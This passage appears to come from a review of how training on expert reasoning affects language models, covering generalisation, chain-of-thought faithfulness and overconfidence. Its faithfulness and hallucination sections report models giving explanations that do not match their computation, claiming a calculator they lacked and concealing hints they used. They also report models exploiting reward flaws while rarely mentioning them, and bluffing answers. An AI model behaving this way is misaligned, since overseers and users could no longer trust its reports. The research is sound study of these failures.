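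### Training on the wrong traces

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces in the training data, so that each maze came with its own correct route but with the A\* search from a different maze. They ran the experiment on new models and on Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from a large body of text. These are the shares of right routes after training on loop-free mazes:

| Model and training data | Same kind of maze | Long corridors | Cave-like, with loops |
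|---|---|---|---|
| New model, routes only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| New model, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| New model, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, routes only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

In the new models, traces swapped in from the wrong maze worked about as well as correct ones. Swapped traces had a larger advantage in models trained on random walls, where they raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%. None of the traces these models wrote was valid, so the models cannot have found their routes by the search they wrote down. Accuracy fell when some of the traces were swapped, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the consistency of the traces matters, rather than their correctness.

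They describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with this, but the table suggests otherwise. Correct traces did better than swapped ones on all five test sets, by 23 percentage points on mazes with long corridors. Swapped traces did worse than no traces on four of the five. These results agree better with Li and colleagues' finding that steps from other traces made a Qwen model worse.

Qwen3-8B also followed the procedure on two kinds of loop-free maze that were not in its training data, and all of its right answers there had valid traces. On the cave-like mazes, only 34% of its right answers had valid traces, and training on the routes alone gave better accuracy. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that the model may have seen maze problems before the experiment, so the 50,000 training examples may not explain all of its success.

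Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the models follow the procedure. The researchers used GRPO to reward the new models for correct routes, regardless of what the traces contained. For the model trained on random walls, accuracy on that kind of grid rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, accuracy rose by ten percentage points and validity by one.

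### Requiring the whole proof

A different reward can make the procedure part of the task. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) applied A\* to logical proofs. The model must prove a statement from given facts and rules. It gets no credit if any step the proof depends on is wrong, so it can't succeed with an invalid argument.

They also measured efficiency, the number of steps in the shortest proof divided by the number in the model's proof. Suppose the facts and rules state that Rex is a dog, dogs are mammals, mammals are animals and dogs bark. Proving that Rex is an animal takes two steps. If the model also derives that Rex barks, its proof is still correct, but its efficiency is 2/3. The average covers only correct proofs, so a model can score well on efficiency while failing most problems.

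Llama-3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters proved almost nothing before training. Supervised fine-tuning on A\* traces, followed by reinforcement learning, brought the larger model to up to 93.5% accuracy and 97.5% efficiency on the ProofWriter dataset. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model given worked examples in its prompt, had 79.6% accuracy and 94.3% efficiency.

Opedal and colleagues tried several rewards. One gave a point for any correct proof. Another also compared the cost of the model's search, x, with the cost of the A\* search, x\*:

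$$r = 2^{\,1 - x/x^*} \text{ for a correct proof, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

A correct proof that takes as much search as A\* earns a reward of 1, and one that takes twice as much earns 0.5. (The paper's formula has a sign error that would reward wasted search, so these values follow the behaviour the paper describes.) Rewarding correctness alone gave the highest accuracy on ProofWriter, while rewards that also depended on the amount of search shortened searches but lowered accuracy somewhat.

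More efficient demonstrations did not always produce more accurate models. On a second dataset with many more possible steps, Opedal and colleagues used SFT on three kinds of search. In the most efficient kind, A\* was given the exact distance to the goal and hardly ever explored a wrong path. Models trained on these traces wrote efficient proofs but solved relatively few problems. The most accurate models were trained on searches with no distance estimate, which explore widely. The researchers suggest that the exact distances are hard to learn when the search is large. A trace that always takes the right step doesn't show how to recognise it, and polished human solutions have the same weakness.

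This study gives stronger evidence than the maze experiments that a model can learn to carry out a procedure correctly. But on the second dataset, the training and test problems had the same range of proof depths, from 5 to 10, and the same amount of branching. The main results therefore show success on new problems of familiar sizes. GPT-3 also succeeded on new multiplication problems of familiar sizes, and failed only when the numbers got longer.

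### Small changes that call for a new method

Following a procedure correctly doesn't help if the problem needs a different one. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle this, using 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard version of each problem, and only the hard version needs a new method.

In one original problem, three of ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people present in order, and each presenter must sit next to the one before. There are 720 possible orders. The second presenter must sit in the middle, so there are ten choices for that person and two ways to arrange the neighbours, and the answer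 is 20/720, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it treated the problem as the original one.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

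The drop in the last column reflects both misuse of the old method and the harder mathematics in the hard versions. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues read 20 failures by each of two models. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to a memorised method or assumption. Those counts are small, but the fault was more prominent in stronger models, which make fewer algebra mistakes. Including the original problem and its solution in the prompt could make results worse, because the model sometimes copied a method that no longer applied.

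Newer models have a smaller gap between their scores on the simple and hard versions. On the 115 problems from MATH's test set, o1-mini scored 20 points lower on the hard versions. The much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 10 points lower, and Song and colleagues found that it did change its strategies on the hard versions.

### Rewarding consistency

Developers can also train a model on groups of related questions, so that a method that works on only one of them gets little reward. *CC-LEARN* (Ye, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) turns each question into a template by replacing the names with blanks. For the question "Are *Control Room* and *Meeting Resistance* both documentary films that involve Iraq?", a Llama model fills the blanks with other films and countries to make five more questions. The student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, writes one short program to answer all six. The program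 looks up simple facts from a second model, which rejects requests to answer a whole question at once.

The student earns 0.2 for each correct answer and a bonus of 0.6 if the program makes more than one lookup, but loses points for refused lookups. Under the consistency reward, the points for correct answers count only if at least four of the six are right. A program with several valid lookups and three correct answers earns 1.2 under the ordinary reward but only 0.6 under the consistency reward. With four correct answers, it earns 1.4 under both.

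On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the untrained model got at least five of the six questions right in 13.6% of groups. SFT on 500 example programs, also written by the Llama model, raised this to 14.4%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 20.8% with the ordinary reward and 22.0% with the consistency reward (both ±3.6 points). On the other four tests, scores with the two rewards differed by a point or less.

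Most of the gain therefore came from reinforcement learning on programs and groups of questions, not from requiring four correct answers. The format also guarantees some consistency because the same program runs on every question in the group. Answers may still differ in quality because the second model has more information about some films than others.

### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

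The best-known answer to this question is the title of Chu and colleagues' paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which can process images, on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then changed the tasks' rules or appearance. Models trained by reinforcement learning performed much better after the changes than models trained by SFT. Chu and colleagues still needed SFT first, because without it the model's output was too irregular for reinforcement learning to work.

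Some results from MATH-Perturb look like memorisation of this kind. MetaMath-13B, a model fine-tuned on solutions to reworked MATH training problems, solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 7.3% of the simple versions, which need the same method. On problems from the test set, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple versions, so most of its apparent skill was limited to problems it had been trained on.

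Later work disputes that this is an inherent fault of SFT. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* attributes much of it to training prompts that never vary. Suppose every prompt in a card game states that a king counts as 10. The model can then ignore that sentence and always use 10, which fails when a new prompt makes the king worth 13. Varying the instructions during training forces the model to use them. Adding written reasoning steps to this varied training made SFT match or surpass reinforcement learning on the study's tests with new instructions and harder problems. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the training data, and proposes filtering it to close the gap in models that process images.

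Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, change the training loss instead. They multiply the loss for each token by the probability the model already gives it, so a token with a probability of 50% has half its usual effect and one with a probability of 1% has a hundredth. This puts less pressure on the model to copy text very unlike its own. They report better results than ordinary SFT on difficult tests in mathematics and programming. The method could do more harm with expert material, where the unlikely token is sometimes the idea the model most needs to learn.

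The original comparison by Chu and colleagues also used a narrow form of SFT, without long reasoning traces, as *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out. The paper adds that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, not whether it gains new ones that generalize.

Reinforcement learning does not always generalise either. In the maze experiments, the model trained with correct traces did better on loop-free mazes after GRPO, and its accuracy on those with long corridors rose from 54% to 62%. It still solved none of the cave-like mazes with loops.

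## Do the written steps show how the model reached its answer?

If a model reasons as an expert does, other experts should be able to check its work. A cardiologist could read an argument laid out as a cardiologist would make it, and object to a particular step, without knowing anything about neural networks. Two organisations have based AI safety proposals on this hope.

### Systems made of readable steps

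Ought (2022), a research organisation building an AI research assistant called Elicit, argued for process-based systems. In such a system, people break a task into smaller tasks that make sense on their own, then supervise each one directly. In an outcome-based system, developers train the whole system to get good final results, and its inner parts take whatever form produces them.

Ought gives the example of deciding whether to take iron supplements. The process begins by making the question precise and searching for papers. It then checks whether each paper reports a randomised trial on people similar to the user, with an acceptable risk of bias. It discards the papers that fail and summarises the rest, or relaxes the question if none remain. A doctor could check any of these steps without waiting years to see whether the supplements helped.

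Ought argues that many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, have hardly any outcomes to train on. People can still trust such work if they understand the plan and its parts, as engineers did with the James Webb Space Telescope. Ought also expects a capable system optimised for a measured outcome to eventually game the measure. The system has less opportunity to do so if each part does a limited job for reasons that people understand.

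This differs from process supervision of a single model. Suppose one component lists the suitable trials and another writes the summary from that list alone. The summary can't depend on anything the first component left out of the list. A single model that writes both the list and the summary can use information that it never writes down.

Ought concedes that outcome-based training has usually been more successful. In computer vision and language processing, models trained end to end replaced earlier, more structured systems. Developers can usually raise a modular system's score by training all its parts together, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess, has a component that looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But because its developers trained all the components together, this component need not represent the game in a way a person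 would recognise.

Ought suggested that an established process-based system could protect itself by having one component reject any change that made the others harder to understand. A reader of the post asked why the people maintaining the system would add such a rule when they would be under strong pressure to optimise for results. One reply was that they have a practical reason to care, because a system optimised only for results may misbehave in unfamiliar situations. Another reader doubted that complicated processes are easier to understand, since thousands of lines of human-written code can be harder to predict than a model trained for a known outcome.

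### Systems that think like people

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, goes further and proposes building systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture wants to copy the logic of human thought without simulating neurons. It calls any computation that nobody understands "Magic", and wants developers to use as little of it as possible and keep track of where it is. The aim is to keep a system's abilities within limits that people can predict from society's long experience of what humans can do. One test is that an organisation should not behave drastically differently if such systems replaced its people.

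The post doesn't explain how to build one, because Conjecture withheld most of the technical details, citing other developers' race to build powerful AI. *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* (Orpheus16 and NicholasKees, 2023) asked for an example experiment and for past work on powerful systems that people can understand. Connor Leahy of Conjecture replied that a follow-up post would come within a couple of weeks, and a later commenter asked whether he still planned to address the questions. On its website, Conjecture describes a more modest approach, in which developers train language models for specific tasks and use them sparingly in systems built from separate components. This is closer to Ought's proposal than to a copy of human thought.

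Critics also doubted that the approach could compete. Conjecture accepts that it is slower and compares it to the chess computer Deep Blue, which needed a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker than the later, simpler AlphaZero. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* quotes two concessions from an interview with Leahy. He said the system would be safe only if a responsible user followed the exact protocol, and he expected that changing a few variables could make it superhuman, and the case for its safety would then fail.

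An amateur chess player raised an objection that applies directly to training with expert strategies, commenting that most of the ability to see good moves comes from an intuition that players develop by solving puzzles and playing games, and can't put into words. Ericsson and Simon similarly describe grandmasters as leaving out of their reports the information that led them to a move. Conjecture counts human intuition as Magic too, and accepts that useful systems will need some Magic. But if expert chess depends mostly on intuition, a program that played well for the same reasons humans do would still be largely unreadable.

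### How a model adds 36 and 59

Both proposals would change how developers build AI systems. Most developers train a single model and read the steps it writes, so it matters whether those steps describe how the model actually reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a test of this on simple addition.

The researchers broke Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity into features, which are patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model reached an answer. To find out what the addition features did, the researchers recorded how active each one was on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

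For 36 + 59, they found two paths working in parallel:

| | Rough path | Exact path |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes from the question | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 |
| What it works out | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Together the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. If the model always combines the paths this way, the rough estimate can be off by as much as four without changing the answer. The exact path uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, as people do. But the two paths don't work like the schoolbook method, in which you need the carry from the ones column before you can add the tens column.

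The feature for adding 6 and 9 also became active in text that contained no sums, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so that volume is from 1959 + 36 = 1995, which the model correctly predicted. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps produce the last digit and isn't just active at the same time.

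The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). When they traced how it had produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. The model had described a correct way to add the numbers, but not the one the researchers saw it use.

Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that the tools may distort some of what it shows. Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They propose that these models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them with a "Clock" algorithm, which works much like moving an hour hand to add hours and also differs from the schoolbook method.

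### Why training on human explanations could cause this

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing sums in its head. The training loss shows how the two can separate. For a text with a question q, an answer a and then an explanation e, the loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(a \mid q) \;-\; \log p_\theta(e \mid q, a)$$

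Any internal method that produces the right digits lowers the first part of the loss. The second part falls as the explanation becomes more like what people write after such an answer, and people write about carrying. An accurate report, such as "I estimated a total near 92 and looked up the last digit", would have a high loss because hardly anyone writes that. The formula doesn't compare the explanation with the computation that produced the answer, so more training on human explanations should make the explanation about carrying more fluent but not more accurate.

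This applies most clearly to explanations written after the answer. When a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it can use those words to work out the next digit. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) argues that imitating a person thinking aloud can be a genuine, if brittle, form of reasoning, because the model uses its own text to test and correct its ideas. The paper cites research showing that writing intermediate steps lets models solve kinds of problems they can't solve in a single step. On those problems, the model must do some of the necessary work in the text.

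That work still need not be what the words describe, as Valmeekam and colleagues' small maze models showed after training on swapped traces.

### Steps written before the answer

Anthropic's researchers also examined steps the model wrote before giving its answer, and found that they matched its computation in one case but not in two others. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote out the steps, and its internal features showed it computing the square root of 64. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which is too hard for the model to calculate directly. The model claimed to have used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the researchers saw no sign of a calculation.

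In the third case, the researchers added to the prompt that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model had to find a cosine and then multiply it by 5, so it worked backward from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. The true value, in radians, is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, changing the suggestion did not change the final answer. The cosine example resembles the forced derivations that DAIL tries to discourage, but here the answer came from a user instead of the training method.

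*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), also from Anthropic, tested hints on a larger scale. The researchers gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. Some hints were remarks that a professor favoured an option, while others put the answer in hidden-looking data or presented it as information obtained without permission. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that left the hint out were usually longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just due to brevity.

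A trace that leaves out the hint can still be partly accurate. The model might work through the question as the trace describes, then use the hint to choose between close answers. Multiple-choice questions may also be easy enough for a model to answer without relying on its trace. But a reader who trusted the trace would still miss something that changed the answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same problem without planting hints. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one thing is larger than another and, separately, whether the second is larger than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. The researchers think the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" for a reason missing from its trace, then built an argument to fit.

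This happened in 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These low rates are compatible with the hint experiments on the same two reasoning models, because the hint figures cover only answers that a hint had changed, while these cover every pair of questions. The question pairs also reveal an unstated influence only when it produces a contradiction. A model that consistently favoured the more famous of two rivers would pass this test even if its traces never mentioned fame.

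### Does the kind of training matter?

SFT on human explanations trains a model to write steps that look like a person's, whether or not the model uses them to reach its answer. RLVR rewards any text that helps produce a right answer, which encourages the model to use its trace but not to make it readable or complete. Process supervision can reduce the number of wrong steps, but a reward model that scores only the text can't determine whether the written steps produced the answer.

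In the hint study, reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a deliberate flaw in the reward. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in less than 2% of their traces. This supports Ought's concern about gaming outcomes, and shows that a readable trace doesn't necessarily reveal the gaming.

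The maze experiments and *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* measured whether the written steps were correct. A model can follow a faulty method and describe it accurately, so these results can't settle whether the steps show how the model reached its answer.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on human experts' writing. A direct test would train three copies of one model on the same problems, one with experts' explanations, one with model-written explanations and one with answers alone. Running the hint experiment on each copy would show whether learning to explain like an expert makes a model's explanations more or less faithful.

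### When a sound explanation is enough

Validity and faithfulness can occur in any combination:

| | The steps reflect the computation | The steps do not reflect it |
|---|---|---|
| **The steps are correct** | The model writes out column addition and uses each digit it writes | The model finds 95 by two parallel paths, then describes carrying |
| **The steps are wrong** | The model always takes the larger root of an equation, and writes that this is its rule | The model picks 0.8 for the cosine to reach the suggested 4, and presents it as a calculation |

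A mathematical proof only needs to be valid. If each step follows from the ones before, the conclusion is true whenever the assumptions are, even if the model found the proof by guessing. Adding a fact can't make a valid proof invalid, so anything the model left out doesn't matter. A teacher who wants a clear worked example for a class also needs only correct steps.

People who read traces to catch misconduct or predict how a model will behave on new problems need the traces to be faithful. If a model correctly describes carrying digits but adds in some other way, its description doesn't help them predict which sums it will get wrong.

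Clinical judgements often require checking both the written argument and how the model reached its answer, because new evidence can overturn a good argument. Suppose a man has chest pain after meals that improves with antacids, and a model argues for acid reflux. Every sentence may be accurate, but the argument is dangerous if it leaves out an abnormal heart tracing. Suppose also that the referring doctor had written "probably reflux", and the model would have diagnosed a heart problem without that note. A specialist who checked only the written reasons would find them sensible and might count the model's diagnosis as a second opinion, when it largely repeated the referring doctor's.

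A model's medical reasoning can match its explanation. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe upper abdominal pain, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom to ask about. The model chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The model's internal features for pre-eclampsia were active before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model asked about reduced appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder or bile-duct problem. However, this was a simple textbook case, and tracing even a short prompt takes a person a few hours.

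Changing the input is a more practical check. A hospital could rerun the chest-pain case without the referring doctor's guess and see whether the diagnosis changes. This check doesn't depend on the trace, but it only detects influences that someone thinks to test.

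## Can learning from experts make a model confidently wrong?

Experts seldom write down guesses. A pharmacist who doesn't know whether two drugs interact looks it up before replying, so nearly all her written answers are confident and correct. A model trained on those answers gets the facts and the confident tone, but not the knowledge or checking behind them. It could learn to write just as confidently about drugs it has no information on.

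### How the loss treats a fact the model doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by whether a model could already answer them. Their model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, always knew who founded Science of Mind (Ernest Holmes), but never knew where Benedict is (Hubbard County). Suppose it gave those answers the probabilities below, and treat each answer as a single token. SFT applies the same formula to both:

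| | Known fact | Unknown fact |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the training data | Ernest Holmes | Hubbard County |
| Probability p before training | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Loss, −log p | 0.05 | 6.91 |
| Push towards the answer, 1 − p | 0.05 | 0.999 |

The last row shows how fast the loss falls as the model's raw score for the answer rises. This rate is about 20 times as high for the unknown fact. The model can lower the loss by memorising where Benedict is, or by becoming more likely to name a county whenever a question mentions an unfamiliar place. "I don't know" would be the accurate reply, but training makes it less likely, as it does any text that differs from the example.

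Leo Gao described a more general form of the problem in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). Experts often act on information that isn't in the training text. If h is what the expert saw and x is what she wrote, a model that never sees h can at best learn

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Suppose a model is trained on doctors' notes about similar patients, but the prompts leave out the blood test. In 30% of cases the doctor writes "potassium is high, so stop the tablets", and in the rest "potassium is normal, so continue". A model that imitates the notes perfectly will write the first sentence 30% of the time and the second 70% of the time, always as if it had seen a result. In Wu and colleagues' dataset, the prompt for a case report of sebaceous carcinoma also omits the evidence behind the diagnosis.

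The imitator's probabilities are well calibrated as predictions of what a doctor would write. But the reader sees only one unqualified statement about potassium, with no sign that the model sampled it from a 30–70 split. Gao's main worry was that nothing in the output shows that information is missing. An expert who knows less than the model causes the opposite problem, because the model learns to request information it doesn't need.

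### New facts and forgotten ones

To measure the damage, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on short factual questions, with answers from Wikidata, a public database, rather than from experts. Before training, they tried each question with ten different prompts and sampled many answers to estimate how well the model knew each fact. They then trained separate copies of the model on facts it knew to different degrees, and tested them all on other questions. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy at the best stopping point, and the second is accuracy after 50 passes through the data.

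| Before training, the model gave the right answer | All test questions | Test questions it had always answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Sometimes, as its top choice | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Only in random samples | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Never | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

Long training on facts the model didn't know made it wrong about many things it had known. It learned the new facts slowly, and most of the harm came as it learned them, so stopping training early avoided much of that harm. The model also got worse at types of question that were not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues thought this supported the idea that the model was learning to give answers it had no basis for.

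A later experiment suggests a different cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) first repeated the result with small Qwen and Llama models. They then taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 percentage points with the realistic names, but by no more than 4 with the codes. If the model were only learning to assert things, both kinds of name should have done equal harm.

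With 10,000 facts, the researchers also tried names that were part realistic and part code. The more closely the model's internal representation of the new names resembled that of real cities, the more it forgot, with losses from 2.1 to 10.3 points. They conclude that new facts interfere with similar old ones, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model slightly more likely to place Milan there too.

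This is good evidence about forgetting, but the experiment didn't measure what the model does with questions it could never answer. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that models' wrong answers to such questions tend to mirror the responses attached to unfamiliar examples in their training data. Expert material could therefore make a model forget related facts and also teach it to reply confidently to unfamiliar questions.

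### Why models keep guessing

Some false answers don't depend on fine-tuning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can't work out a birthday from a pattern, so the date has to be in its training text, preferably more than once. The paper's analysis predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the original training text appear there exactly once, the base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

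Later training could teach the model to admit doubt, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of success earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues list grade answers in this way. They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering with a chance p of being right is then

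$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure should decline. (The paper gives the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

RLVR usually gives the same 1 or 0 as these tests, so a wrong answer scores no lower than a refusal to answer. Gao had expected reinforcement learning to improve calibration because an overconfident agent would get less reward, but this reward doesn't penalize false certainty. As this reward would suggest, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse questions that have no answer, such as how far a train travels in three hours when its speed isn't given.

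### Calibration after reasoning training

Researchers often measure calibration by sorting answers into bins according to the model's confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE), which *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses along with a version that counts only overconfidence, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

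Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer but gets 60% right has an ECE of 0.30.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found values above 0.3 for every model it tested on mathematics, mostly because of overconfidence. The overconfidence got worse during RLVR as confidence rose further. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an older measurement on multiple-choice questions, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards.

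Neither reinforcement learning nor SFT always harms calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), reinforcement learning slightly reduced the ECE of a small Qwen model, to 0.135. The paper attributes this to better accuracy, not better judgement. If a model always claims 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gap between confidence and accuracy halves, but its confidence still doesn't help identify the wrong answers. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, SFT on a teacher model's traces improved calibration on medical questions. None of these figures comes from training a model on human experts' reasoning, so it is still unknown whether experts' writing makes a model more overconfident than a teacher model's writing does.

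### Sounding like an expert

Readers usually can't see a model's probabilities, so they judge by the text. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that the text can be misleading. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's own, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better.

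On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the same training either failed to improve the models or made them worse. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator both explain how two machine-learning methods differ. Both answers give an overview, a list of differences and then a summary, but ChatGPT's is mostly correct and the imitator's is entirely wrong. The crowd workers had no special knowledge of the subjects and little time to check the answers. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same trends.

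Imitation worked when the examples matched the test. A model trained on 6,000 ChatGPT answers came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on a test of factual knowledge when the training questions resembled those in the test. The researchers' view was that the student model's original abilities set the limit. Later successes with teacher-written traces in mathematics fit this view, since those students already knew much of the mathematics.

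The raters' mistakes still matter, even though the models are old. Language models now grade many benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues warn that these graders may sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct. Models trained with rubrics have also earned marks by claiming to meet the criteria. But the 2023 experiment tested lay readers, so it doesn't show how often a specialist would accept a wrong answer because it was well written.

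### Errors that the experts make

In the cases so far, the experts were right and the model learned the wrong lesson from them. But experts also make mistakes. For instance, wording can affect people's choices, so a treatment with a 90% survival rate sounds better than one with a 10% death rate. Language models show many such biases, and Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, traced which stage of training they come from.

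The researchers fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two collections of instructions and responses, each originally used with one of the models. They trained each model on each collection three times and measured 32 biases. Models with the same original training had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same collection, which suggests that the fine-tuning data was not the main source of the biases. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

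Fine-tuning still had a large effect on some biases. One test measures belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, "roses need water and flowers need water, so roses are flowers" is a bad argument for a true statement. On one version of this test, scored from −1 to 1, OLMo went from 0.00 before its original fine-tuning to 0.53 afterwards. Itzhak and colleagues argue that fine-tuning brings out a tendency already present in the model. That would explain why the groups followed pretraining, but nobody observed the tendency directly, and the groups were only loosely separated.

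The fine-tuning data was also general, and a large set of case reports from doctors who share one habit, such as settling on a diagnosis too early, might shift a model more. The study still suggests that removing biased examples from an expert dataset won't be enough, because the model has already learned from a much larger body of human text.

Outdated practice and disagreement among experts affect the model through the training loss, as the missing blood test does in Gao's example. Suppose 60% of the specialists in a dataset recommend surgery for a condition and 40% recommend a drug. SFT trains the model to give each recommendation about that often, and to sound as confident as the specialists who made it. If they are split because a trial discredited surgery halfway through the period the data covers, the loss still weights the old advice the same as the new. RLVR with an answer key rewards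 only the answer the key's author preferred, so the disagreement doesn't appear in the reward at all.

### Training a model to know its limits

The simplest remedy is to train the model only on what it already knows or can work out. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, removing the unknown facts prevented most of the damage from long training. For reasoning, a developer can have the model write its own solutions and train it on the correct ones. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.5% to 83.1% after training on the original human solutions, but rose to 94.6% after training on its own. However, this remedy can leave out what the model doesn't know, which is often why developers pay for expert material.

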